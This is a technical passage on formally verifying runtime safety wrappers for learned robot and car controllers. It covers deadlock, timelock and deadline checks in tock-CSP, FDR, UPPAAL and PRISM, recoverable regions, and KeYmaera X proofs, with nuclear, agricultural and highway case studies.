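As the example shows, the robot's software can deadlock even if the wrapper alone cannot. The most direct remedy is to model all the parts and use FDR to search their combined states. The number of combined states can grow quickly. Three controllers with 209 states each could have up to 209³, or about 9.1 million, but they usually reach far fewer because they have to synchronize on shared events. A search of that size is feasible, but larger systems may need an argument based on properties of the individual parts.

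A proof that the wrapper alone is free of deadlock extends easily to the whole system if the components it interacts with never refuse an event that the wrapper is ready for. The wrapper can then do everything in the system that it can do alone. A ground pilot can meet this condition by accepting new commands at any time and letting each one replace the last. A learned controller may freeze and send nothing, so it cannot be trusted to meet the condition.

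The wrapper therefore needs some possible event in every state that does not depend on the learned controller. Engineers can test this by blocking the controller's requests in the model and running the deadlock check again. Miyazawa and colleagues use the same technique on a foraging robot. They make the event *obstacle* impossible and check with FDR whether the robot's state machine is still deadlock-free, which covers the case where the robot never meets an obstacle. The speed limiter described earlier would pass such a test, because in each of its six states the sensor can report either *near* or *clear*.

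A more general condition covers systems in which the parts sometimes refuse each other. Suppose each part always has a next event when it runs alone, no event involves more than two parts, and the connections between parts form no loop. Then the system is deadlock-free if no two connected parts can ever be waiting for each other.

The reason is that if the system deadlocked, every part would still be ready for some event, so it would have to be waiting for a neighbour that refuses that event. We can follow a path from any part to the neighbour it is waiting for, then to the neighbour that one is waiting for, and so on. Because there are finitely many parts, the path must eventually revisit one. If the connections contain no loop, it can do this only by turning straight back, which means that two neighbours are waiting for each other. The condition forbids exactly this, and the original wrapper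 and pilot violate it after the first reading.

If the nuclear robot's navigator and ground pilot communicate only through the wrapper, the three controllers form a chain, and checking the two neighbouring pairs is enough. Suppose the ground pilot also reports each arrival at a waypoint directly to the navigator. All commands still pass through the wrapper, but the connections now form a triangle. The navigator may be waiting for an arrival report, the pilot for a command, and the wrapper for a request. No two are waiting for each other, but none can proceed. Checking the pairs would miss this deadlock, so the engineers would have to check all three controllers together.

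Refinement can reduce the work of such checks and keep their results valid when the software changes. Engineers can write a short specification for each part and prove once that the specifications, running together, are deadlock-free. If each real part refines its specification in the failures-divergences model, the real system is deadlock-free too, because this kind of refinement cannot add refusals. If the developers later replace the ground pilot, they need only check the new version against the pilot's specification. Refinement in the traces model is too weak because even a part that does nothing satisfies it.

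Checking only the whole system is also risky. Suppose the navigator also sends a regular heartbeat signal that no other component has to answer. If the wrapper and the pilot block each other, the heartbeat can still occur, so the whole system always has a next event. FDR would report no deadlock, even though the robot could no longer receive a command. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the heartbeat out of the model or checking the wrapper and the pilot as a pair.

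### The result for the nuclear robot

Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the wrapper's state machine, SafetyWrapper_SM, with and without time. Both checks used the failures-divergences model.

| Version | States | Transitions | Deadlock-free | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 209 | 415 | yes | yes |
| Timed | 209 | 624 | yes | yes |

They report no deadlock result for the navigator, wrapper and ground pilot running together. The table therefore doesn't show whether the wrapper and its neighbours could block each other, as in the worked example.

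For the wrapper alone, the untimed result is useful, especially in combination with A4, the assertion that each radiation reading leads to the correct speed. Abeywickrama and colleagues formulate A4 in the traces model, so by itself it would accept a wrapper that stopped for good after an Amber reading, because such a wrapper never sends a wrong speed. Deadlock freedom rules out such a wrapper. A wrapper that can neither deadlock nor livelock must eventually offer some event, and after an Amber reading A4 permits only the speed command 1. If A4 holds, the wrapper will therefore offer the correct speed after every reading it accepts. The ground pilot still has to accept the command, and the untimed model puts no limit on how long that may take.

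The timed result probably adds much less. The timed model has the same number of states as the untimed one and 624 − 415 = 209 more transitions, exactly one per state. The simplest explanation is that each state has gained a single *tock* that leads back to the same state, although other combinations of added and removed transitions could produce the same totals.

Other RoboChart models make the inference more plausible. When a model has clocks, its timed version must also track elapsed time, which usually changes the number of states. Miyazawa and colleagues' gas-detecting robot has 70 states without time and 504 with it, and their model of a swarm robot has 15 and 4,427. A wrapper without clocks or deadlines would have no elapsed time to track, so its state count could stay at 209.

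If every state allows a *tock*, time can always pass, and a deadlock check that counts *tock* as an event will succeed no matter what else the wrapper can do. Miyazawa and colleagues note that a process offering only *tock* is free of timelocks but not of deadlocks in the useful sense, because it refuses everything else. In the version of RoboTool that they describe, the automatic checks for timed models include timelock freedom but not deadlock freedom. RoboStar's report on the swarm robot, *Alpha Algorithm*, leaves the deadlock results for the timed model blank and explains in a note that this model can be used to establish the absence of timelocks but not, in general, of deadlocks.

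Engineers can still write a timed deadlock assertion themselves. *RoboChart Tool Manual* (Baxter, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2025) gives a grammar that lists "deadlock-free" and "timelock-free" as separate properties and allows "timed" before either. The grammar does not specify whether *tock* alone counts as progress in a timed deadlock check. If *tock* does count, the timed result for the wrapper shows only that time can pass. It is safer to rely on the untimed result for deadlock freedom and to treat the timed one as evidence that there are no timelocks.

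UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks, has a stricter definition. The query is

A[] not deadlock

where A[] means "in every reachable state". UPPAAL calls a state deadlocked if no action is possible in it, however long the system waits. Waiting alone is therefore not progress. Abba and co-authors developed an automatic translation from tock-CSP to the kind of model that UPPAAL accepts. Anyone using this query on a translated model should first find out whether *tock* has become an ordinary action, because UPPAAL would then count it as progress after all.

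### Useless wrappers that pass

Even the strict version of the property allows a wrapper that protects nobody. Here is one that takes a requested speed *v* and sends the same speed to the ground pilot:

FORWARD = *request*?*v* → *command*!*v* → FORWARD

It always has a next event, it never livelocks, and its response to each request is fixed. It therefore satisfies A1 and A2, although it forwards every command and never looks at a radiation reading. At the other extreme is a wrapper that accepts every request and sends nothing:

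BLOCK = *request*?*v* → BLOCK

This one is also deadlock-free and deterministic, and the robot never receives a command.

The speed limiter has sensible rules but a subtler version of the same weakness. It is deadlock-free, yet a flickering sensor can keep it from ever answering a request. Deadlock freedom requires only that some event is possible, but for a wrapper it matters which one. To rule out these cases, engineers have to specify which event they need, for example by requiring that a speed command of 0 follows every Red reading.

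## How is a deadline on a mode change proved?

A wrapper can respond to every Red reading with speed 0 and still respond too late. Its designers can rule this out by proving that it meets a deadline. Because a mode is internal to the wrapper, they usually put the deadline on something visible, such as the speed command that comes with the new mode. They then add time to the model and search it for a trace that misses the deadline, as they would search for a violation of an untimed prohibition. The main risk is a faulty model in which time can stop before the deadline, because the search will then find no violation.

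### Time as an event

In tock-CSP, each *tock* event marks the passing of one unit of time, and all other events are instantaneous. Every process in the model takes part in *tock*, so any of them can stop time from passing by refusing *tock*. If *red* stands for a Red reading, *halt* for the speed command 0, and one unit for 0.1 seconds, the trace ⟨*red, tock, tock, halt*⟩ describes a wrapper that halts the robot 0.2 seconds after the reading.

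Baxter, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti (2021), in *Sound reasoning in tock-CSP*, build deadlines from two small processes. *Wait d* lets exactly *d* units pass and then finishes. *StopU* refuses every event, including *tock*. A process *P* with a deadline of *d* units is then

P ▶ d = P △ (Wait d ; StopU)

The semicolon means "and then". The triangle runs both sides together, and a unit of time passes only if both allow it. For the first *d* units, *P* behaves normally. After that, the right-hand side blocks *tock*, so *P* has to finish without any more time passing.

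A specification that allows the wrapper two units to respond is

SPEC = *red* → ((*halt* → Skip) ▶ 2) ; SPEC

where Skip means "finished". It permits some traces and forbids others:

| Trace | Permitted by SPEC? |
|---|---|
| *red, halt* | yes |
| *red, tock, tock, halt* | yes |
| *red, tock, tock* | yes, since *halt* can still come in time |
| *red, tock, tock, tock* | no |

The wrapper has missed the deadline once the third *tock* occurs, whether or not *halt* comes later. A late response therefore produces a finite trace that the specification does not allow, and FDR can find it with an ordinary refinement check in the traces model. The same check also detects a wrapper that never responds, provided that time keeps passing.

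The simplest wrapper, WRAPPER = *red* → *halt* → WRAPPER, fails the check. It is ready to send *halt* at once, but the event also needs the ground pilot, and time can pass while the wrapper waits. FDR would return the trace ⟨*red, tock, tock, tock*⟩. Tock-CSP makes internal events urgent, meaning that time cannot pass while one is possible, but events that involve the outside world are not urgent.

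Engineers can also make *halt* urgent. *Model checking Timed CSP*, by Armstrong, Lowe and colleagues, describes an operator in FDR that gives chosen events priority over others, so that *tock* cannot occur while *halt* is possible. The wrapper then passes the check, but only on the assumption that the ground pilot accepts the command as soon as the wrapper offers it. Whether the wrapper meets a response deadline therefore depends partly on the component that receives the response.

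### How a stopped clock hides a late response

Another way to make an event urgent is to write a deadline into the model of the wrapper as well as into the specification. The deadline in the specification is a limit that FDR tests, whereas the deadline in the model is an assertion that the wrapper meets that limit. If the assertion is false, time stops in the model.

Suppose the wrapper needs three units to process a reading, but its designer has given the model a deadline of two:

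SLOW = *red* → ((Wait 3 ; *halt* → Skip) ▶ 2) ; SLOW

After *red* and two *tock*s, *Wait 3* can only continue with a third *tock*, which the deadline blocks, so the process is in a timelock and no further event can happen. The longest trace is ⟨*red, tock, tock*⟩, which SPEC allows, so the check passes even though the wrapper never sends *halt*. On the real robot, the third time unit passes and the robot keeps driving.

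In the extreme case, a process that does nothing and also refuses *tock* meets every deadline. Baxter and colleagues quote Bill Roscoe, who introduced tock-CSP, describing such states as "breaching the laws of nature by preventing time from progressing". They keep these states in the language because deadlines require them.

A model can also stop time from advancing without refusing *tock* outright. If the wrapper and the radiation monitor keep sending each other confirmations that take no time, infinitely many events can occur before the next *tock*, so the third *tock* may never come. This is called Zeno behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues give a simple test for it, which is to hide every event except *tock* and check for livelock. Any endless run of events without a *tock* then becomes an endless run of internal events, which FDR can detect.

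A sound proof of a deadline therefore needs a refinement check, a check for timelocks and a check for Zeno behaviour. Engineers who run only the refinement check could mistake a failure for a repair, because adding a deadline to the model removes FDR's report of a late response even if the system would still respond late.

### What starts the clock

In CSP, *red* happens when the wrapper accepts the reading, which may be later than when the sensor first offers it. A wrapper could refuse all readings for ten time units after starting up, then answer each one immediately. It would satisfy SPEC, because no trace would contain *red* followed by three ticks without *halt*, but the robot might have spent those ten units in dangerous radiation.

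A check in the failures model would catch this wrapper because the wrapper refuses *red* when SPEC is ready for it. But the standard failures model records only what a process refuses at the end of a trace, and Baxter and colleagues show that this is not always enough when time is involved.

Their example, adapted to a robot, is a specification that either offers a choice between *slow* and *halt* or refuses both forever. The implementation either offers only *halt* or refuses both forever. This counts as a refinement in the standard model. Yet an observer could see the implementation refuse *slow* and then, one time unit later, accept *halt*. The specification can never do that, because once it has refused *slow* it refuses *halt* too. Baxter and colleagues therefore define a model that records refusals before every *tock* and give an encoding that lets FDR check refinement in it.

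### Whole ticks and real time

Real programs can respond at any instant, not just on a tick. Suppose a reading arrives at time 0.9 and the wrapper responds at 3.0. The response takes 2.1 units and misses a deadline of 2. Rounding both times to the nearest whole number gives 1 and 3, which are 2 units apart, so the response appears to meet the deadline.

Armstrong and colleagues use a result called digitisation to show when this doesn't matter. They choose a pivot between 0 and 1, then round each time down if its fractional part is below the pivot and up otherwise. With a pivot of 0.95, the times 0.9 and 3.0 become 0 and 3, and the response is late again. If the deadline is a whole number of units, every late response stays late for at least one pivot. If every delay in the model is also a whole number, each rounded trace is also a possible trace of the model. When both conditions hold, a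 search limited to whole-number times will find a violation if one exists.

The theorem applies to Timed CSP, an older continuous-time notation with no way to stop the clock. The theorem doesn't automatically cover a RoboChart model with deadlines.

### The same check with a clock

UPPAAL avoids rounding because its state machines, called timed automata, have real-valued clocks. *UPPAAL in a nutshell* (Larsen, Pettersson and Yi, 1997) presents it as a tool for checking safety and bounded liveness, which means that a response occurs within a deadline.

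An engineer can check the two-unit deadline by adding an observer, a small automaton that monitors the wrapper's events without affecting them. The observer has one clock, *x*.

| Observer's state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | *red* | Waiting, with *x* set to 0 |
| Waiting | another *red* | Waiting, with *x* unchanged |
| Waiting | *halt* | Idle |
| Waiting | *x* exceeds 2 | Late |

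The query is

A[] not Observer.Late

which asks whether the observer stays out of Late in every reachable state. The observer plays the same role as SPEC, with Late in place of the missing trace.

The second row is easy to get wrong. If every *red* reset the clock, readings that arrived once per unit would keep postponing the deadline, and a wrapper that never responded would pass. The observer must also accept every event at every moment. If it refused a second *red*, for example, it would prevent the behaviour it should monitor.

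Timed automata can have timelocks too. A designer can make the wrapper leave a state within one time unit by attaching an invariant such as "stay here only while *y* ≤ 1". If the only way out is to send *halt* and the ground pilot is not ready, time cannot pass beyond *y* = 1. The observer's clock then never exceeds 2, so the query succeeds. UPPAAL's deadlock query will miss this fault if another component can still send a heartbeat signal that takes no time. One remedy is to add a component that only counts time units, and to check that it always completes the next one.

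### Three robots compared

An agricultural robot is a good example of a system with a proved deadline. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (robots and autonomous systems) describes the robot and its safety controller (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025). Safe-ROS and the nuclear robot have similar requirements, but their developers published weaker properties.

| Robot | Requirement in words | Property written for the model checker | Time limit in the property |
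|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural robot | Protective action when the robot detects a person | The right actions follow each detection | 2 units |
| Safe-ROS | Immediate stop when an obstacle is within 5 cm | If the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped | none |
| Nuclear robot | Immediate change of speed when radiation rises | The next event after each reading is the right speed command | none |

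### A proved deadline on a strawberry farm

The agricultural robot treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light (UVC), which can injure people's eyes. A camera system detects people near the robot and reports whether each person has been trained to work around it and which zone they are in (Green, Yellow or Red, with Red the most dangerous). The safety controller responds according to five requirements.

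| Requirement | Person | Zone | Required actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Trained | Green | Sound the alarm |
| R2 | Untrained | Green | Sound the alarm and slow down |
| R3 | Trained | Yellow | Sound the alarm and slow down |
| R4 | Untrained | Yellow | Turn off the UVC light and stop |
| R5 | Either | Red | Turn off the UVC light and stop |

The RoboChart model has four parts. One receives the detections and passes them to the other three, which control the light, the speed and the alarm. The model omits the robot's ordinary driving commands, so the proof covers how fast the safety controller responds, but not whether it intercepts every command.

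Adam and colleagues wrote all five requirements as a single process in tock-CSP. It accepts a detection, requires the matching actions within two time units, and then starts again. For R1, the central expression is

EndBy(activateAlertCall.True → SKIP, 2)

EndBy is FDR's name for the deadline operator. For R2, the specification runs two EndBy expressions in parallel, because the alarm and the slower speed may come in either order as long as both are in time. FDR checked that every timed trace of the controller is also a trace of this specification. The check took a few seconds and found no counterexample.

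The proof assumes that at least one time unit passes between detections. Adam and colleagues needed this assumption because their specification does not allow another detection until the controller has completed its response to the previous one. Two detections at the same instant would therefore violate the specification, however fast the controller was. Since the check succeeded, we can also infer that the modelled controller always finishes one response before it accepts the next detection.

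However, two people can easily appear at once. If the camera reports a trained worker in the Green zone and an untrained visitor in the Red zone in quick succession, the proof does not cover the case, even though a prompt stop matters in it. Developers could have the camera system report only the most dangerous detection in each unit, or rewrite the specification to allow overlapping responses.

The assumption also limits how long a unit can be. Adam and colleagues give the deadline in units, not seconds. If the camera system could report a detection every 0.1 seconds, a unit could be at most 0.1 seconds, and the controller would have at most 0.2 seconds to respond. A longer unit would make the deadline easier for the software to meet but would break the assumption.

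They also found the model to be deadlock-free and deterministic. Determinism rules out livelock, but they do not mention a timelock check, which would still be worth running.

The deadline applies to the software's call to turn off the light or stop the robot, because that call is the event in the specification. The wheels stop some time after the call.

### From "immediately" to "eventually"

To formalise the Safe-ROS requirement of an immediate stop, Benjumea and colleagues used FRET, a tool that translates structured English into logic. FRET can express explicit time limits, but the model checker they used for the agent cannot. They therefore left the timing at FRET's default, "eventually", which gives

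always (*too_close* → eventually *stopped*)

This sets no time limit, as Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest extracting the agent's code for a separate check of its real-time properties.

The formula also refers to the agent's beliefs instead of facts about the robot. The agent adds the belief *stopped* after requesting a stop, without measuring wheel speed, so the belief means little more than that the agent has asked to stop.

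The environment that Benjumea and colleagues built for the model checker may have a further weakness. It replaces the laser scanner and supplies the agent with observations, but the method they print for generating these observations returns either *stopped* or nothing, chosen at random, and never *too_close*. If no other part of the environment supplies *too_close*, the agent never believes that it is near an obstacle. The formula is then vacuously true, because it only requires something to happen after *too_close*, and even an agent with no plans would satisfy it. A simple test is to run the model checker on the property that the agent never believes *too_close*. If that property holds, the original result is vacuous.

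A useful deadline for Safe-ROS would have to cover the whole chain from obstacle to motor command. Suppose the laser scans every 0.1 seconds, the agent takes up to 0.05 seconds to decide, and the planner sends a velocity command every 0.2 seconds. In the verified model, the interceptor sends a zero command only when it receives the next velocity command. The response to an obstacle that appears just after a scan could therefore take 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.35 seconds, even if messages travelled instantly. Engineers could prove a deadline for each part and add them up, but the total would have no limit if even one part were only proved to respond "eventually".

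### A deadline claimed for the nuclear robot

Abeywickrama and colleagues write that they formally verified the nuclear robot's wrapper to ensure "compliance with mode-transition deadlines". The assertion they print for mode switching, A4, does not establish this, because it begins with the word "untimed" and its specification contains neither *tock* nor a deadline operator.

A4 fixes only the order of events. Even combined with deadlock freedom, it allows the speed command 0 to come a millisecond or a day after a Red reading.

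A timed version needs only a small change. In the notation that Adam and colleagues use, the case for Red would be

radiationLevel.in.Red → EndBy(cmdVelocity.out.0 → SKIP, *d*)

with a number in place of *d*, and similar lines for Amber and Green. Abeywickrama and colleagues might have intended A5, the assertion about immediate changes of speed, to serve this purpose. But they give A5 only in words, without a number of units or a formal specification.

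The wrapper's model probably would not pass a timed check on its own. Its state counts suggest that every state allows *tock* and that *tock* leaves the state unchanged. If so, any number of ticks can pass between a Red reading and the speed command, and FDR would find a violation for every choice of *d*. This would not necessarily be a fault in the design. The engineers would first have to add the assumption that the ground pilot accepts commands immediately, and then make the speed command urgent.

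### A formula that asks for the wrong thing

The properties for the nuclear robot's PRISM model include another attempt to express that the wrapper reacts to critical radiation. The property is called P_critMode, and Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval. The formula is

P>=1 [ F (rad=2 & sw=2) ]

Here *rad=2* means the latest reading is critical, *sw=2* means the wrapper is in Emergency Retrieval, and F means "eventually". The formula requires that, with probability 1, a mission reaches a moment when both conditions are true. A robot patrolling a clean building would violate it because the robot would never get a critical reading.

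We can work out from the printed model how often such a reading occurs. A mission has up to four moves. On each move, the robot enters a forbidden zone with probability 0.01, which ends the mission. Otherwise, it takes a new reading, which is critical with probability 0.02. The probability that a given move produces a critical reading is therefore 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, and the probability that the mission continues without one is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. The battery does not cut the mission short, because even at full speed it still has 40 points before the fourth move and the threshold is 30. The probability of at least one critical reading is

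0.0198 × (1 + 0.9702 + 0.9702² + 0.9702³) ≈ 0.076.

Critical radiation and Emergency Retrieval can coincide only in a mission with a critical reading, so they coincide in at most about 7.6% of missions. P_critMode requires 100%, so it is false for the printed model, and no improvement to the wrapper could make it true. P_warnMode, the property for warning-level radiation, has the same form and is also false, since a similar calculation gives at most about 28%.

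Other properties in the same list have the right form. P_stopped, for example, is

P>=1 [ G (sw=2 -> vel=0) ]

where G means "always". It requires speed 0 whenever the wrapper is in Emergency Retrieval and requires nothing at other times. It holds in the printed model because the command that switches the mode to Emergency Retrieval also sets the speed to 0 in the same step.

The requirement that critical radiation triggers Emergency Retrieval needs both operators:

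P>=1 [ G ( rad=2 => P>=1 [ F sw=2 ] ) ]

The property means that whenever a reading is critical, the wrapper will eventually enter Emergency Retrieval with probability 1. A mission without a critical reading also satisfies the property. To require entry within *k* steps, an engineer replaces F with F<=*k*.

### A race between two modules

The corrected formula reveals a different problem, in the model itself. After a critical reading, the wrapper can switch to Emergency Retrieval, but nothing in the model stops the navigator from moving to the next waypoint first. If it does, the reading at the new location usually overwrites the critical one, and the wrapper never reacts to it.

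How often this happens depends on how PRISM chooses between commands when several are possible at once. The PRISM manual says that the conditions for different commands usually do not overlap in simple Markov chains, the kind of model used here. Egolf (2024), in *Probability queries for non-determistic transition systems*, asked on the PRISM forum what happens when they do. Dave Parker, a PRISM developer, replied that within a single module of a Markov chain, PRISM picks one of the possible commands uniformly at random, but that synchronisation between modules complicates matters. The nuclear model has two modules, but no command synchronises them, so the same rule plausibly applies. For Markov decision processes, which PRISM also supports, PRISM's *Composition and synchronisation* describes the choice between modules as nondeterministic, with no probabilities attached.

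If the choice is uniform, the navigator acts before the wrapper half the time after each of the first three moves. The mission ends after the fourth move and the robot cannot move again, so the wrapper always reacts eventually. Working backwards through the four moves shows how the printed model compares with one in which the navigator waits until the wrapper has responded to any critical reading.

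| | Printed model | Navigator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a critical reading | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Missions in which critical radiation and Emergency Retrieval coincide | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| P_critMode | false | false |
| Corrected formula without a deadline | false | true |

In the printed model, more than a third of the missions with a critical reading never enter Emergency Retrieval. This is probably an artifact of how the two modules fit together, not a prediction about the robot. But a real navigator could also keep driving while the wrapper is still processing a reading. The corrected formula would expose that fault, whereas P_critMode gives the same result for the faulty model and the repaired one.

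Even the repaired model cannot guarantee a deadline. In Patrol, the wrapper can also accept a request for a heading or a velocity, and each request takes up a step. With three equally likely commands, the probability that the wrapper has still not switched to Emergency Retrieval after *k* steps is (2/3)ᵏ, or about 13% after five steps. This probability never reaches zero, so the formula with F<=*k* is false for every *k*. To meet a deadline, the wrapper would also have to stop accepting requests as soon as a critical reading arrives.

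A step in this model is a single command by one module rather than a unit of time, so a request counts as much as a drive to the next waypoint. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe their property P_timeBound as completing the mission within five navigation steps, but its bound also counts requests and changes of mode. Adam and colleagues also used PRISM in an earlier phase of their own project, with separate state machines for the robot, the detection system and the people nearby. They synchronised all the machines on a common tick, so a bound on the number of ticks can be read as a bound on time.

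## How early must the wrapper take over to keep the machine physically safe?

A proved deadline on a mode change ends when the wrapper sends a command, but the machine is still moving then. The wrapper must therefore take over while the machine still has enough room to stop or turn away. How early that is depends on the machine's speed, its brakes and every delay between the hazard appearing and the wheels responding.

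### From hazard to standstill

Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a robot. The sensor has to register it, the software has to decide what to do, a message has to reach the motors, and the motors have to respond. During all of this the robot continues at its old speed *v*, and only then does it begin to brake. If the delays add up to τ seconds and the robot brakes at a constant rate *b*, it stops after a distance of

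*d* = *v*τ + *v*² / 2*b*.

Safe-ROS requests a stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. If the total delay were 0.15 seconds and the robot braked at 2 m/s², which are illustrative figures and not measurements of that robot, it would travel 0.15*v* + *v*²/4 metres before stopping from a speed of *v* metres per second. To stop within 0.05 metres, it could travel at no more than about 0.24 metres per second.

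| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered at 0.24 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.05 s | 1.2 cm |
| Computation | 0.03 s | 0.7 cm |
| Communication | 0.02 s | 0.5 cm |
| Actuation | 0.05 s | 1.2 cm |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 0.12 s | 1.4 cm |
| Total | 0.27 s | 5.0 cm |

The robot travels most of its 5 centimetres before it starts to brake. With no delay, it could drive at up to 0.45 metres per second. With the 0.35-second delay calculated earlier for a chain of scanner, agent and planner, it could drive at only 0.13 metres per second, even if the motors responded instantly. At 1 metre per second with the original 0.15-second delay, the threshold would have to be 40 centimetres.

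The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 27 centimetres in the time it takes the robot to stop, so a 5-centimetre threshold would not prevent contact.

A program can take much longer to respond than its own running time, because other tasks use the same processor. In *Soteria*, Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues (2025) modelled how ROS 2 schedules tasks and used UPPAAL to search for the worst case. In their example, which uses made-up timings, a driving program needs 5 milliseconds to sense, 20 to compute and 5 to act, and three unrelated tasks need another 20 in total. The longest possible delay from sensing to acting was 50 milliseconds, of which the driving program accounts for only 30. A delay budget has to use this worst case, because an obstacle may appear when the processor is busiest.

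### The recoverable region and the switching rule

Stopping is only one way to keep a machine safe. The general concept is the recoverable region. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, define it as the set of states from which the fallback controller guarantees that the machine meets its safety specification. A state includes speed as well as position. For a robot at distance *x* from a fixed obstacle, with a fallback controller that brakes at once, the region consists of all states in which

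*x* > *v*² / 2*b*.

A robot moving at 0.4 metres per second needs 4 centimetres to stop. If it is only 1 centimetre from the obstacle, it is already outside the region and braking can't prevent a collision. The wrapper therefore has to act before the machine leaves the region. It must hand over to the fallback controller if the AI's next command could take the machine outside the region before the wrapper's next chance to intervene.

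*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) gives the exact condition. Let η be the time between checks, *U* the set of unsafe states and *R* the recoverable region. In state *x*, the wrapper must reject command *u* if

Reach≤η(*x*, *u*) ∩ *U* ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(*x*, *u*) ⊄ *R*.

The first part means that the machine could reach an unsafe state before the next check. The second means that it could be in an unrecoverable state at that check. This is slightly more lenient than requiring the machine to stay in the region throughout, because the fallback controller can take over only at a check.

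A short induction proves that this rule works. The machine starts in the recoverable region. If the wrapper accepts a command, the machine stays safe until the next check and is then in the region again. If the wrapper rejects it, the fallback controller takes over, and by definition it can keep the machine safe from any state in the region. Either way, the machine is in the region at the next check, where the same argument applies.

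For example, suppose a robot is 5 centimetres from an obstacle and moving at 0.2 metres per second. The wrapper checks every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback controller again brakes at 2 m/s² without delay.

| Request | Distance left at next check | Speed at next check | Distance needed to brake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 3 cm | 0.2 m/s | 1 cm | accept |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2 cm | 0.4 m/s | 4 cm | reject |

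If the brakes took 0.05 seconds to respond, the robot holding its speed would need 2 centimetres to stop instead of 1, and the wrapper could still accept the command. Engineers have to account for such delays when they define the region.

Designers rarely know the exact recoverable region of a real machine, and they don't need to. A smaller region inside it is also sound, provided that the fallback controller keeps the machine within that smaller region. With a smaller region, the wrapper sometimes intervenes earlier than necessary.

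In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues designed a wrapper that waits as long as is provably safe before taking over. It leaves the main controller alone in "safeable" states, where a safe manoeuvre will still be available at the next decision, and takes over in "critical" states, where the manoeuvre has to begin now. They applied it to ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision-avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The delay in this case includes the pilot's response to the first advisory, which may take up to 5 seconds.

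The simulations used encounters chosen because ACAS X's advice had allowed a near mid-air collision. The wrapper prevented all of these near-collisions as long as the sensor noise matched the proof's assumptions. Under much stronger noise, which the proof did not allow for, it reduced the near-collision rate from about 90% to about 45%. A wrapper that intervenes at the last safe moment has no margin for errors that its model leaves out.

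### Proof in differential dynamic logic

Platzer's safety formula, P → [α]Q, is written in differential dynamic logic. The system α is a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations for the machine's motion, so a single proof can cover both the software's decisions and their physical consequences.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a toy car. Its position *p* must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity *v* directly, at least once every *T* seconds. The hybrid program repeats two steps:

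1. Choose any *v* for which *p* + *Tv* > 0.
2. Let the car move according to *p*′ = *v* for at most *T* seconds.

During the second step, the car's position lies between *p* and *p* + *Tv*. Both are positive, so the car stays safe and the next round begins with a positive position. Proving that one round is safe therefore proves that a trip of any length is safe. The program lets the controller choose any permitted *v*, so the result also holds for a neural network if something enforces the condition in step 1.

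KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks every step of such proofs. Because *T* is a symbol, engineers can substitute their own machine's reaction time without a new proof. A companion tool then derives the wrapper's formula from the proof.

#### A neural network on the highway

Prebet and colleagues then proved a wrapper for a simulated highway car. The proof covers two cars in a single straight lane. The main case is the one in which the controlled car drives behind the other, and it rests on these assumptions:

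- The controller runs at least once every *T* seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least *b*. Sometimes it may brake harder, but the proof doesn't rely on that.
- The car in front can brake at any moment, at a rate of up to *B*, which is at least as large as *b*.
- Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit.

Let *x*₁ and *v*₁ be the position and speed of the controlled car, *x*₂ and *v*₂ those of the car in front, and *L* the length of a car. The cars must be at least *L* apart, and the controlled car is in the recoverable region if they would still be more than *L* apart after both had braked to a stop:

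*x*₁ + *v*₁² / 2*b* + *L* < *x*₂ + *v*₂² / 2*B*.

This combines the weakest braking the controlled car may have with the hardest braking the car in front could manage. If the controlled car instead accelerates at rate *a* until the next check, up to *T* seconds later, it needs an extra distance of

(1 + *a*/*b*) (*v*₁*T* + *aT*²/2).

The second bracket is the distance the machine covers before the next check. Multiplying it by 1 + *a*/*b* adds the extra braking distance due to the machine's higher speed.

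Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with *b* = 4 m/s², *B* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 seconds (again invented figures). The controlled car needs 50 metres to stop and the car in front needs 40. Holding its speed until the next check takes the controlled car another 10 metres, so the gap between the cars must exceed 20 metres. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² until the next check instead, the gap must exceed about 25.4 metres. With a gap of 23 metres, the wrapper would let the network hold the car's speed but not accelerate.

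The network chooses among braking, idling and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues tested two wrappers based on the same formula. The monitor brakes whenever the network's choice is unsafe, while the shield picks the safe action that the network rates highest. They ran each version 1,000 times, starting from recoverable states. In the simulator's normal traffic, the car in front rarely brakes. In a second setting, it makes an emergency stop and the controlled car can use only its weakest braking.

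| Traffic | | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

Prebet and colleagues remark in their slides that the network on its own looks good in normal traffic. When they tried to prove it safe without a wrapper, the verifier returned 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour. They started the simulator from these regions and produced 538 crashes even in normal traffic, all of which braking would have avoided. A second network, which they trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-stop runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions.

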